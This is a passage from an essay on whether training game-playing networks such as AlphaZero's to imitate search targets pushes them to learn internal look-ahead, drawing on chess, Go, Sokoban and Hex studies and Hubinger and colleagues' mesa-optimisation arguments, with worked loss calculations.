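| KLENT | Prior reweighted by predicted Q-values | None | No | Untested |
| Stockfish-trained chess networks | Engine evaluations or best moves | Many steps | No | Pins readable; look-ahead untested |
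| DRC in Sokoban | Rewards | None | No | Routes that the network builds, compares and follows |
| Searchformer | Written searches and plans | The whole search | Yes, as text | Untested |

The DRC shows the clearest internal planning, and it learned without any search. Look-ahead therefore does not require imitating search, though imitation could still make it more likely than another training target would. None of these experiments compared the internals of two networks that differed only in their targets, so the case for or against this effect rests mostly on arguments about the loss.

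### What a network saves by foreseeing a reply

A policy network learns most from a search when the search selects a different move from the one the network initially rated highest. Braun notes that a promising move may turn out to have a strong reply, and a less obvious move may lead to a better position. If nothing on the current board reveals the reply, the network can't predict the training target well without foreseeing that reply.

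Suppose that 2% of the training positions are like this. In each of them, the search target puts 0.93 on the right move, which is close to the average that Sandmann and colleagues measured for T82's forgotten puzzles. The other numbers are invented. A network without look-ahead gives the right move a probability of 0.05, and look-ahead raises this to 0.5. If the other moves keep their relative probabilities, the loss in each of these positions falls by

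0.93 · ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.07 · ln(0.5/0.95) ≈ 2.10 nats

Averaged over all positions, the saving is about 0.04 nats.

Pressure is measured by comparing a network that looks ahead with the best one that doesn't, so using a starting probability of 0.05 means assuming that heuristics are almost useless in these positions. The next table shows how the saving shrinks if heuristics work better or such positions are rarer.

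| Probability without look-ahead | Saving per position (nats) | Average saving if 2% of positions are like this | Average saving if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 0.042 | 0.0021 |
| 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.022 | 0.0011 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |

Look-ahead also takes up capacity that the network could use for other things. With the top row's numbers and 2% of positions, the pressure would become negative if losing that capacity raised the loss in the other 98% by more than about 0.043 nats. With the bottom row's numbers, the threshold would be 0.009 nats.

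Even if look-ahead reduces the average loss only slightly, that reduction can become a large share of the loss that training could still remove. Suppose that early in training, 0.5 nats of removable loss remain in each ordinary position. Look-ahead then accounts for about 8% of all removable loss. If further training leaves only 0.02 nats in each ordinary position, the share rises to about 68%. We might therefore expect look-ahead to develop late, after the network has learned the more common patterns.

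This assumes that the search finds the right move. If a very short search or a faulty learned model gives a winning sacrifice a target probability of only 0.02, raising the network's probability for that move from 0.05 to 0.5 would increase its loss by 0.58 nats. If the search missed the sacrifice like this in half of the positions and the network couldn't tell which half, looking ahead would reduce the loss by an average of 0.76 nats per position instead of 2.10.

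### One method for many positions

Hubinger and colleagues give a more general reason to expect networks to learn search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can supply P bits in total, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. The network itself can do x bits of optimisation in each situation, but training has to spend f(x) bits to produce a network with this ability. The optimisation that each situation receives is

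(P − f(x))/N + x

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, while the network can apply all of its own effort to the one it faces. The best x is where f′(x) = N, provided training can supply that many bits. For example, if f(x) = 100x², the best x is 0.5 bits for 100 situations and 5 bits for 1,000. Training a network to work out its own answers is therefore more useful when the task is more varied.

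N counts only situations that have nothing useful in common. Chess has far more positions than any program can visit in training, but they share many patterns, so N is smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model and add that x has an upper limit because a network has limited computation.

They also argue that search can take less space to encode than a long list of rules, because searching with good heuristics is a single strategy that works in every position of chess or Go. Pressure to keep a network simple therefore favours search, while pressure to keep it fast favours heuristics worked out in advance. A policy network faces both, because it has a limited number of weights and must answer in one pass. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. The conjecture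 concerns full search with an internal objective, so a network that doesn't do this might still follow a line of play for a few plies.

### Patterns that give the same answer

The main argument that imitating search does not press a network to look ahead is that the policy loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs. A network that recognises a typical sacrifice can therefore reach as low a loss as one that works out the checkmate.

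A network can play Go well by recognizing patterns. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, says that a ten-layer network with perhaps fewer than 3 million parameters, trained to predict expert moves, can probably beat most human players. He compares such a network to a person who glances at a board and knows from experience who is winning, without playing out the game.

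Jones noticed something similar in Hex, where a program with twice its opponent's computation wins two-thirds of the time. The same win rate appears in a toy contest where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that each Hex program may have a pool of strategies that grows with its computation, and that the player who picks the better strategy wins. Under this account, a stronger network would have more strategies to choose from but no special method for looking ahead. Jones says the match may be a coincidence, and many other processes could produce the same ratio.

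Sandmann and colleagues also cite research in which neural networks did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. If heuristics can replace a procedure as regular as addition, they could plausibly replace calculation in chess too.

However, imitating search would put no pressure on a network to look ahead only if heuristics could reach the same loss with the same capacity. Whether a sacrifice works can depend on the exact squares of many pieces. If ten yes-or-no facts about the board decided the result in an irregular way, a network that stored each case would need 1,024 entries. A mechanism that works out where a piece could go next might handle all of these cases with the same weights, and could help in other positions as well.

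In chess, at least, training produced a look-ahead mechanism, which T82 reuses at different points in a line. The forgotten puzzles show that learned caution can override this mechanism. Sandmann and colleagues stress that both come from the same training objective. The loss seems to have favoured look-ahead in some positions and heuristics in others, so the total pressure to look ahead depends on how common each kind of position is.

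### Hundreds of evaluations in one pass

Jang finds it mysterious that a ten-layer network can "amortize" such a deep search, that is, do the work during training so that it can answer quickly. A network with a fixed number of layers can't repeat, one after another, the hundreds of evaluations that the search uses to produce a training target.

A network doesn't have to repeat the whole search to imitate it, because the target contains only each move's share of the visits. Many simulations explore moves that turn out to be bad or recheck moves already found to be good. In the chess puzzle with the knight sacrifice, three plies are enough to determine the best move, and a network that follows only those plies can predict the target well. The network can also process many squares at once in each layer.

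Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, a working example of tree search inside a network. It learns Q-values and runs a small tree search over hidden states as part of calculating them. Its designers built in the tree, but Hubinger and colleagues think a sufficiently flexible network could in principle learn a similar algorithm by itself.

The number of layers limits how far a network can look ahead. T82's look-ahead has almost faded by the seventh move of a line. Jang says that training gradually moves the work of AlphaGo's search, which ran on a large computer, into the network, which can then do all of it in one pass. But AlphaGo Zero is rated far above its raw policy, which suggests that much of the work stays in the search.

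This limit also affects how much a longer search can add to the pressure to look ahead. Suppose a network can follow a line for at most six plies. If the search finds a win at the fifth ply, the network can better predict the target by looking that far ahead. A win at the fifteenth ply makes the target harder to predict, but the network can't reduce the extra loss by looking ahead, so the loss remains unless it learns a pattern that predicts the target.

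Hubinger and colleagues expect networks that can store intermediate results to learn search more easily, because they have more time to finish a computation. The DRC, which carries its plans from one move to the next, fits this prediction.

Gradient descent must also be able to reach the mechanism through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. Look-ahead may be easier to reach than full search because looking even one extra ply ahead can be useful. In Sokoban, for instance, weights that extend a route by one square already help with boxes close to their targets.

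### Does the external search make look-ahead redundant?

Another objection is that AlphaZero already has a planner. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the more optimisation programmers build in, the less the learned part has to do, which could make mesa-optimisation less likely. Their example is hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search, which they say "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers".

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes made a similar argument in the comments on *A mesa-optimization perspective on AI valence and moral patienthood*, a forum post about whether AI systems could have good or bad experiences. Byrnes argued that training did not produce the optimiser in AlphaGo and MuZero, because people wrote their search. Another commenter replied that gradient descent trained their networks too, and could in theory have produced mesa-optimisers. Byrnes admitted having no proof that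 the network doesn't run its own search, but suspected that it doesn't, because "there seems to be no incentive for that" when the system already has a planner. Byrnes also doubted that residual networks can run such a search.

The policy loss compares the target with the network's own output, before any search has used that output. When the network misses a sacrifice, its loss is high even if the search would have found the move anyway. Learning to look ahead could therefore lower the network's loss, even though it may add little to the strength of the whole program, which already searches.

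Suppose a sacrifice wins the game, worth 1 point, and every other move leads to a draw, worth 0. As before, the network's look-ahead raises the raw policy's probability for the sacrifice from 0.05 to 0.5. With a long search, the program finds the sacrifice 99% of the time without that look-ahead and 99.5% of the time with it.

| What training rewards | Gain from look-ahead in this position |
|---|---|
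| Winning with a long search | 0.005 points |
| Winning with moves sampled from the raw policy | 0.45 points |
| Matching a search target of 0.93 | 2.10 nats |

We can't compare the last row directly with the others, because points and nats are different units. But the external search makes the gain in points 90 times smaller and leaves the saving in the policy loss unchanged. That saving exists only because the search provides the target of 0.93.

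The objection from hard-coded search is much stronger when the training loss applies to the output of the whole system. MCTSnet, for example, applies its loss to the move probabilities computed after the search, whereas AlphaZero applies its loss to the policy that goes into the search. Training MCTSnet therefore puts less pressure on the small networks inside it to predict the results of the search.

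AlphaGo Zero selected networks partly by how well they played with search, using test matches between new and old networks. A network whose look-ahead merely duplicated the search would have gained little advantage in these matches, but they only decided between versions already trained on the loss.

A network can be under much more pressure to look ahead when it has to win without any external search. Hubinger and colleagues have this case in mind when they suggest that a strong chess network would plausibly need an internal tree search. The DRC in Sokoban learned under this pressure, and so did BT4 when it played against itself without search. Neither case shows how strongly training on a search target presses a network to look ahead.

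Forum discussions about how well AlphaZero plays without search also tend to focus on playing strength. Some participants describe the network as a cache of the search's results and credit it with nearly all of the program's strength. They think the search mainly corrects the network when it occasionally misses something a few moves ahead. Others reply that the network is much weaker without search, especially in Go. AlphaGo Zero's ratings and the results of MuZero's raw policy on 9×9 Go support this second view.

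The word "cache" is misleading if it suggests stored answers, because the network also has to judge positions that no search has visited. If the search mostly corrects what the network misses a few moves ahead, the target would differ from the network's output mainly in positions where a short look-ahead would have helped, and training on these positions would press the network to look ahead.

In the exchange with Byrnes, the other commenter suggested that a value network is also more likely to do some kind of search itself if it learns to predict the results of games played with MCTS, and Byrnes agreed. To predict who will win, the network has to anticipate what two searching players will find, without help from the external search. The same reasoning applies to the policy head, which has to predict the outcome of a search directly.

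External search can still reduce the pressure to look ahead indirectly, by keeping traps that both players can avoid out of the training games. In the invented example, if these traps fell from 2% of positions to 0.1%, the average saving would fall from 0.042 nats to 0.0021, even though the target in each remaining position would be as hard to match as before. Starting some training games just before such traps would restore part of the pressure without changing the search or the loss.
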